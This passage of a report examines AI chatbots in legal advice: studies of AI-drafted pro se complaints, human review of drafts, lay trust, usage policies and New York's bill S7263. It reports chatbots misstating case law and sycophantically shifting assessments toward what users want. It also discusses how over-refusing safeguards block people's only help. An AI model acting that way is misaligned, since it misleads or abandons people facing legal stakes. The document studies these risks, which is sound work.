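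The last figure rests on about 36 complaints, so the true share could plausibly be from 13% to 23%. Shah and Levy describe the sample as federal civil complaints, which could include some that lawyers wrote. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the detector is proprietary and its workings can't be inspected. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which partly answers this objection by showing that it rarely mistakes older human writing for AI. That result doesn't show how many AI drafts the detector misses after a person has edited them. A detector also can't tell whether someone used ChatGPT to correct their grammar or to ask whether they had a case.

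The other study, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), did look only at self-represented plaintiffs. It covers 12,842 complaints in civil rights and miscellaneous statutory cases, and its method is open to inspection. It scores each complaint on how uniform its sentence lengths are, how varied its vocabulary is and how often it uses words typical of AI. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT existed, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of earlier complaints that scored as high. That left 13.9% of the complaints written without a standard court form since ChatGPT's release, or 9.8% when complaints on those forms are included. The scores measure style, so a rise in them is only indirect evidence of AI use.

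Self-represented litigants are also filing more. Shah and Levy found that their share of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, stayed near 11% for two decades, then rose to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. By mid-2025, their cases had 38% more docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) per case in the first 180 days than before ChatGPT. This fits the insurer's complaint about excessive filings, though Dela Torre's are an extreme example.

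Neither study shows that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law suggests other reasons, including reduced federal enforcement, which leaves people to bring their own cases. The staff losses it cites date from 2025 and 2026, so they can't explain the rise in the 2024 fiscal year, but they may have contributed to later increases.

AI-flagged complaints look more professional but have not clearly done better in court. Among freely written complaints, Cohen-Sasson found a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words in the flagged ones and 4.4 in the rest. Of the cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. Of the cases with a clear judgment, plaintiffs won about 3 of the 47 flagged ones and 28 of the 333 others. These wins are too few to tell whether the win rates differ.

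The higher dismissal rate doesn't prove that AI made anyone's case worse. Chatbots may have helped people file weak claims they would otherwise have given up on. Self-represented plaintiffs also lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, before these chatbots existed, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

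## Conditions for using chatbots in legal advice

Long before chatbots were available, people who went to court without a lawyer usually lost, so a chatbot can be useful without matching a good lawyer. But it must leave its users better off than they would be without it. Whether it does depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do and on who, if anyone, checks the answer.

### Three ways to use a chatbot

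- **A member of the public alone with a chatbot.** The user supplies the facts, judges the answer and bears the cost of any mistake.
- **An advice service that reviews drafts.** The model writes a draft, and a trained person approves, corrects or discards it before the client gets any advice.
- **A lawyer who checks sources.** The lawyer reads the provisions and cases the model cites, reaches a conclusion and is answerable for it to the client and the regulator.

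People who use a chatbot on their own for legal questions mostly want advice about their own situation. In *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, Mohseni and Spanakis (2026) used a model to label real chatbot conversations and found 1,367 with legal content. In 71% of these, the user wanted personal or practical guidance, most often about their rights and options. In nearly a third of those conversations, the user asked for guidance only after the first message, so screening only the first message would miss the request.

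Many users also leave out the facts of their situation. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, describes a study of 3,847 questions that people put to a GPT-4 tool for Czech law. About 70% of the questions included no such facts. A human adviser would ask for them, but the models in DLawBench often ended interviews without asking.

### What review removes and what it adds

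Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. In 40 of those it cites a source that doesn't exist, and in 160 it cites real sources but reaches the wrong conclusion. The numbers in this table are invented to show how different checks change the result, assuming reviewers correct every mistake they catch.

| Check | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong | Wrong answers left |
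|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Confirm that each source exists | 40 | 0 | 160 |
| Full review that catches three-quarters of errors | 150 | 0 | 50 |
| The same review, but the reviewer also spoils 5% of right answers | 150 | 40 | 90 |

A better model doesn't help if reviewers become less careful. If the chatbot made only 100 mistakes but reviewers had come to trust it and caught just half, 50 wrong answers would still get through.

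Reviewers sometimes overrule correct answers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested 66 law students on debt cases from Los Angeles in which the defendant had not responded. The students checked whether each case met seven legal requirements, most of them from California statutes. The researchers randomly gave some students an assistant built on GPT-4.1, which recommended an answer and highlighted the supporting passages in the court file.

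Averaged over the seven requirements, students were right 88% of the time without the assistant and 94% with it, and they worked about a quarter faster with it. The assistant alone was right 93% of the time, so human review added only about one percentage point. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They must also have rejected roughly 3% or more of its correct recommendations, because their final accuracy was so close to the assistant's.

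At Citizens Advice, a British network of advice charities, a supervisor checks every draft from its AI tool, Caddy, before the adviser sees it, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy, an AI support tool for advisor teams* (2025). An adviser types in a question while helping a client, and Caddy drafts an answer from trusted sources such as government guidance. According to the UK government's page *Caddy*, supervisors in a randomised trial passed on 80% of drafts unchanged, and the whole process took about four minutes. Advisers with access to the tool were 1.5 times as likely to resolve a client's problem.

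The 80% is the share of answers that supervisors approved, although Stanford Law School describes it as the share that were correct. If supervisors missed any errors, it includes wrong answers. Sargeant found no evaluation of a UK justice tool that tested whether human oversight works, even though official guidance treats such oversight as the main safeguard.

Review is safer when the model has fewer legal questions to answer. The Money Advice Trust, a debt charity, uses AI to draft letters confirming advice that an adviser has already given. The adviser knows what the letter should say, so mistakes are relatively easy to spot. The charity's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that in pilots covering more than 500 letters, over 45% needed no changes and another 47% needed only small edits.

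The time available for review often limits what a service can offer. Sargeant contrasts two public chatbots. Before launch, Beagle+, run by a legal education charity in British Columbia, answered about 70% of 42 difficult questions correctly. Its developers later reported over 99% accuracy across 5,300 conversations that lawyers had reviewed. Part of that improvement may reflect easier questions. Alaska's court system started testing a probate chatbot on 91 questions, but cut the set to 16 because staff couldn't keep up with the checking.

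Legal Services Corporation's *Results from the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid* describes an early trial of AI adoption in legal aid, which provides free legal help to people on low incomes. Staff received paid AI tools, and a random group also got support such as office hours and examples from colleagues. The supported group had better outcomes, but the trial measured uptake and user experience, not accuracy, so it is weak evidence of whether clients got better advice.

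### Why a wrong conclusion is harder to catch than a missing source

Anyone can detect an invented case by searching for it, but to catch a wrong conclusion, a reviewer has to read the source, work out what it requires and compare that with the facts. This is most of the work the chatbot was supposed to save. Errors are also harder to notice in a well-written answer because it lacks the usual signs of carelessness.

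In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders describe AI tools citing real cases that don't support their answers. One who had used the AI tools in Westlaw and LexisNexis gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a real case that doesn't say so. Only someone who reads the case would find the error.

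*AI's Impact on Consumer Advice* (2026), from the network of European Consumer Centres (ECC-Net), reports that consumers sometimes arrive with court judgments that an AI tool made up. Advisers then spend a long time checking them, though the check at least gives a clear result.

Asking the model to explain itself may make its errors harder to catch. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking information that an AI tool had extracted from documents. Those who received a model's explanation relied on the tool too much and were less likely to notice its errors, and there were signs that complex answers made this worse. The task was not legal advice, but the result suggests that reviewers need to see the source text, not only the model's account of it.

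### What lay people trust

People without legal training can't easily do this kind of check, and many like what chatbots tell them. For *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues collected answers from GPT-4o and from lawyers to 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law. Participants rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

| Participants | Source of advice | Average for GPT-4o | Average for lawyers |
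|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 50 | Shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 78, in a repeat of the experiment | Hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

Participants preferred the model's advice when they didn't know where it came from, but showed no clear preference when they did. In a third experiment, 110 other people guessed the source of each answer and did better than chance. The preference therefore doesn't seem to come from people mistaking the model for a lawyer.

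The differences are small, only three lawyers wrote the human answers, unpaid and with instructions to be brief, and nobody in the experiments had to act on the advice. Still, the ratings measured confidence, not accuracy, which matters when the advice is wrong. For example, a homeowner asked about a council's refusal to allow a coloured metal fence. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits usually needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, with exceptions such as conservation areas. GPT-4o advised complying with the council. It cited section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, which exists but concerns obligations that landowners take on towards councils. Someone who followed this advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

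Using a chatbot can increase people's trust in it without improving their judgment of its answers. Sargeant describes a study in which 15 Americans asked Google's Bard for help with a fictional eviction notice. Their average trust in the tool rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6, but they didn't notice when it gave misleading or inapplicable information, and they mostly disregarded warnings about its limits. Seven treated the answer as a starting point for further research, which is a much safer way to use it.

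*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined 153 Reddit posts from users who had used AI for their own legal problems. Only 17.3% mentioned checking the output independently, and more than half of those had compared several models. Some of the others may have checked without saying so, and people who post on Reddit may not be typical.

Comparing answers from different models is better than not checking at all, but it can create false confidence because the models may give the same answer when the court ruled otherwise. This often happened with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the split appeals.

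### The rules in December 2026

OpenAI's rules restrict people who build legal tools more clearly than people who ask ChatGPT about their own problems. In October 2025 the company banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* explains that ChatGPT would still answer legal questions, though some users thought the ban meant it would stop.

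The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) in force since 20 November 2026 is narrower. It bans "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a professional, bans claims that the AI holds professional credentials, and requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes legal actions. A tenant who asks about their own deposit doesn't seem to break these rules, but a company that sells an unsupervised tenancy adviser built on OpenAI's models probably does. The policy binds OpenAI's customers, so it doesn't stop ChatGPT itself from giving tailored advice.

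New York legislators have considered making chatbot operators liable for professional advice. The first draft of Senate Bill S7263 would have barred a chatbot from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that the law reserves for licensed professionals, according to the law firm Dechert. Users could have sued the business that owned, operated or deployed the chatbot, but not a developer that only licensed the underlying technology, according to *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026).

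Gonzalez (2026), the sponsor of New York's chatbot bill, describes it in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* as a measure against impersonation, and argues that chatbots should meet the same standard as people who pretend to hold a licence. But the first draft could also have covered a chatbot that never claimed to be a lawyer and only told a tenant that the landlord had paid late. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends. Clark (2026), in *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance*, reports that a technology trade group says the bill would hinder even basic information.

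The bill has not become law. The Senate amended it on 26 May 2026 and returned it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) still lists it there. The two-year legislative session ends with the year, and supporters would then have to reintroduce the bill. New York did enact a chatbot law on 28 October, but it concerns how companion chatbots behave with children (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

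Lawyers already have a duty to check AI output. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) cites guidance from the American Bar Association and bodies in four states that tells lawyers to understand what generative AI can and can't do before using it for clients. Under the Association's Formal Opinion 512, how much lawyers should check depends on the tool and the task. In federal court, Rule 11 requires whoever signs a filing to have made a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. The rule also covers people who represent themselves, so Dela Torre was responsible for the motions she signed even if ChatGPT wrote them.

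A regulator can also authorise an AI-based service and hold people accountable for it. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, which the SRA calls the first purely AI-based firm it has approved. The firm helps businesses and individuals recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims process. According to The Legal AI Index's *Garfield.Law*, its AI does not propose case law, because it might invent cases, and named solicitors remain responsible.

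The Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026) reports that one of Garfield's clients, a freelancer with unpaid fees, won £7,000 at Wandsworth County Court in June 2026. Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case* reports that clients have started more than 600 claims and that the firm says it has recovered or resolved over £500,000. These figures show that people use the service, but they don't measure how often its documents contain mistakes. Garfield's narrow scope makes it easier to supervise than a chatbot that answers questions on any area of law.

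### Safeguards for people asking on their own

Giving the model the right text is the best-supported condition. In the French tax test, access to dated versions of the law raised accuracy from near zero to near perfect. A user can copy the whole provision from an official website, including its definitions and exceptions, and check that it was in force when the events happened. The British government's chatbot uses only official guidance, and its accuracy rose from 76% to 90% during development, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). Better models contributed to that increase. However, a model will usually follow a wrong or outdated text just as readily. Pasting in the laws of all fifty states is also impractical, so a fifty-state survey needs a system like STARA that reads each state's provisions.

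The question should also name the country, and the state or region where laws differ within it. Sargeant reports that in Ryan and Hardie's 2024 test of English legal questions, 21% of first answers applied the wrong jurisdiction's law. Naming the place removes one cause of error but doesn't fix the shortage of local material. Sargeant cites another study in which hallucination rates averaged 45% for questions set in Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Giving the date of the events can also help. A hint about timing helped GPT-5.4 on the Chinese cases governed by old law.

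Neutral wording reduces a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user, especially if it hides which party the user is, as in Christian and Mazor's self-blinding experiment. A tenant can also start a new chat and ask the same question while posing as the landlord. If the answer changes, the tenant shouldn't rely on either version. A consistent answer may still be wrong, like the misreading of "ends" in the deposit example.

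Repeating the question in new chats can reveal an unstable answer. If a model gives one of two possible answers in 70% of runs, three runs have a 63% chance of including at least one disagreement (1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³). If it gives that answer in 95% of runs, the chance falls to about 14%. Three matching answers are weak evidence that a model is stable, because a model that gives each answer half the time would still produce three matching answers a quarter of the time. They are even weaker evidence that the answer is right.

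The user still needs to read the provision and compare each of its conditions with the facts. Someone who can't do that should get help before signing, paying or filing anything that would be hard to undo.

### Testing whether a user's hopes change the answer

Developers can test for sycophancy much more thoroughly than users can. Stanford Law School's essay on the Nippon Life case proposes a test for what it calls preference sensitivity, meaning that the user's desired conclusion affects the chatbot's assessment. The essay divides a legal conversation into four stages:

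1. The chatbot explains the law in a way that takes account of the user's facts.
2. It applies the law to the user's situation.
3. It changes its assessment to match what the user wants.
4. It recommends an action or writes a legal document.

According to the essay, a chatbot goes from giving legal information to giving legal advice when it applies the law. Sycophancy, where the chatbot changes its assessment to please the user, makes the conversation more likely to lead to a court filing.

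In the test, the developer first compares the chatbot's answers with and without a hint that the user hopes a lawyer's letter is wrong. The assessment should stay the same, including the sources cited and the action recommended. The developer then changes a fact that matters, for instance by saying that the client never signed the release, and the answer should change. This second step catches a chatbot that gives the same answer whatever the facts. A refusal counts as an answer, so a chatbot can't pass by declining to engage.

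The test needs many runs because a chatbot's answers vary even without a hint. If a hint raised the share of answers favouring the user from 50% to 60%, a developer would need about 400 runs of each version to detect the difference reliably. The essay also recommends testing whole conversations, because a chatbot's answers may not change after one hint but may shift gradually as the conversation continues.

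The essay proposes this test but reports no results. A chatbot could pass it and still be inaccurate. For example, it could ignore every hint and respond to changes in the dates, but always count the deposit deadline from the wrong event.

The essay also suggests two safeguards for live conversations. Before giving an individual recommendation or drafting a document for filing, the chatbot should ask for missing facts, separate the user's claims from what the record shows, and set out the counterarguments. If the conversation involves a deadline, possible criminal charges or an adverse final judgment, or if the user already has a lawyer, the chatbot should stop and send the user to a licensed lawyer.

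The essay argues that chatbots shouldn't refuse to help as soon as a user mentions their own case, because that would block the only help many people can get. The same objection applies to a safeguard that makes the chatbot stop when a deadline comes up. A tenant who has five days to respond to an eviction claim and can't find a lawyer urgently needs to know about the deadline. The safeguard would do less harm if the chatbot first stated the deadline and explained how to respond or ask for more time.

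### When the alternative is no advice

The main argument against restricting chatbots is that many people have no one else to ask. Owens and colleagues cite an estimate that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems. Worledge and colleagues report that about three-quarters of civil cases in US state courts involve someone who can't afford a lawyer, and that defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases in Los Angeles. Someone who would otherwise ignore a claim and lose automatically could be much better off with an imperfect answer that gets them to respond.

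The tolerable error rate depends on the stakes. If 800 of 1,000 answers are right and 200 are wrong, users as a group benefit as long as the average wrong answer does less than four times as much harm as the average right answer does good. If review reduces the wrong answers to 50, that limit rises to 19 times. This assumes that users would otherwise have had no advice and done nothing. A polite letter asking for a deposit back is probably worth the risk even without review, because the landlord can simply refuse. Dismissing a lawyer or dropping a valid claim just before a deadline is much more dangerous.

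The calculation leaves out costs to other people. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026), two lawyers point out that a lawyer who gives reckless advice can face malpractice claims and disbarment, while AI providers have so far faced neither. Opponents also have to pay to answer poorly founded filings, as Nippon Life says it did in Illinois. These are good reasons to restrict drafting court papers more than explaining statutes. They are weaker reasons to stop chatbots from answering legal questions altogether, because a tenant who only asks when a deposit is due imposes no such costs.

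Help with writing may also fail to help people win. Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting from access to remedies, and the higher dismissal rate among AI-flagged complaints shows why this distinction matters. In Stanford University (2026), the law professor David Freeman Engstrom blames much of the problem on court procedures "built by lawyers for lawyers". A chatbot can explain these procedures to a tenant, but only the courts or the legislature can simplify them.

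Neither supporters nor opponents of restricting chatbots' legal advice have good evidence of what happens to people who rely on it. Sargeant found no study that followed anyone in the UK whose legal problem was handled with AI assistance. A useful trial would randomly offer people with similar problems a chatbot, a chatbot with human review, or existing help, and record whether they met their deadlines, kept their homes or recovered their money.
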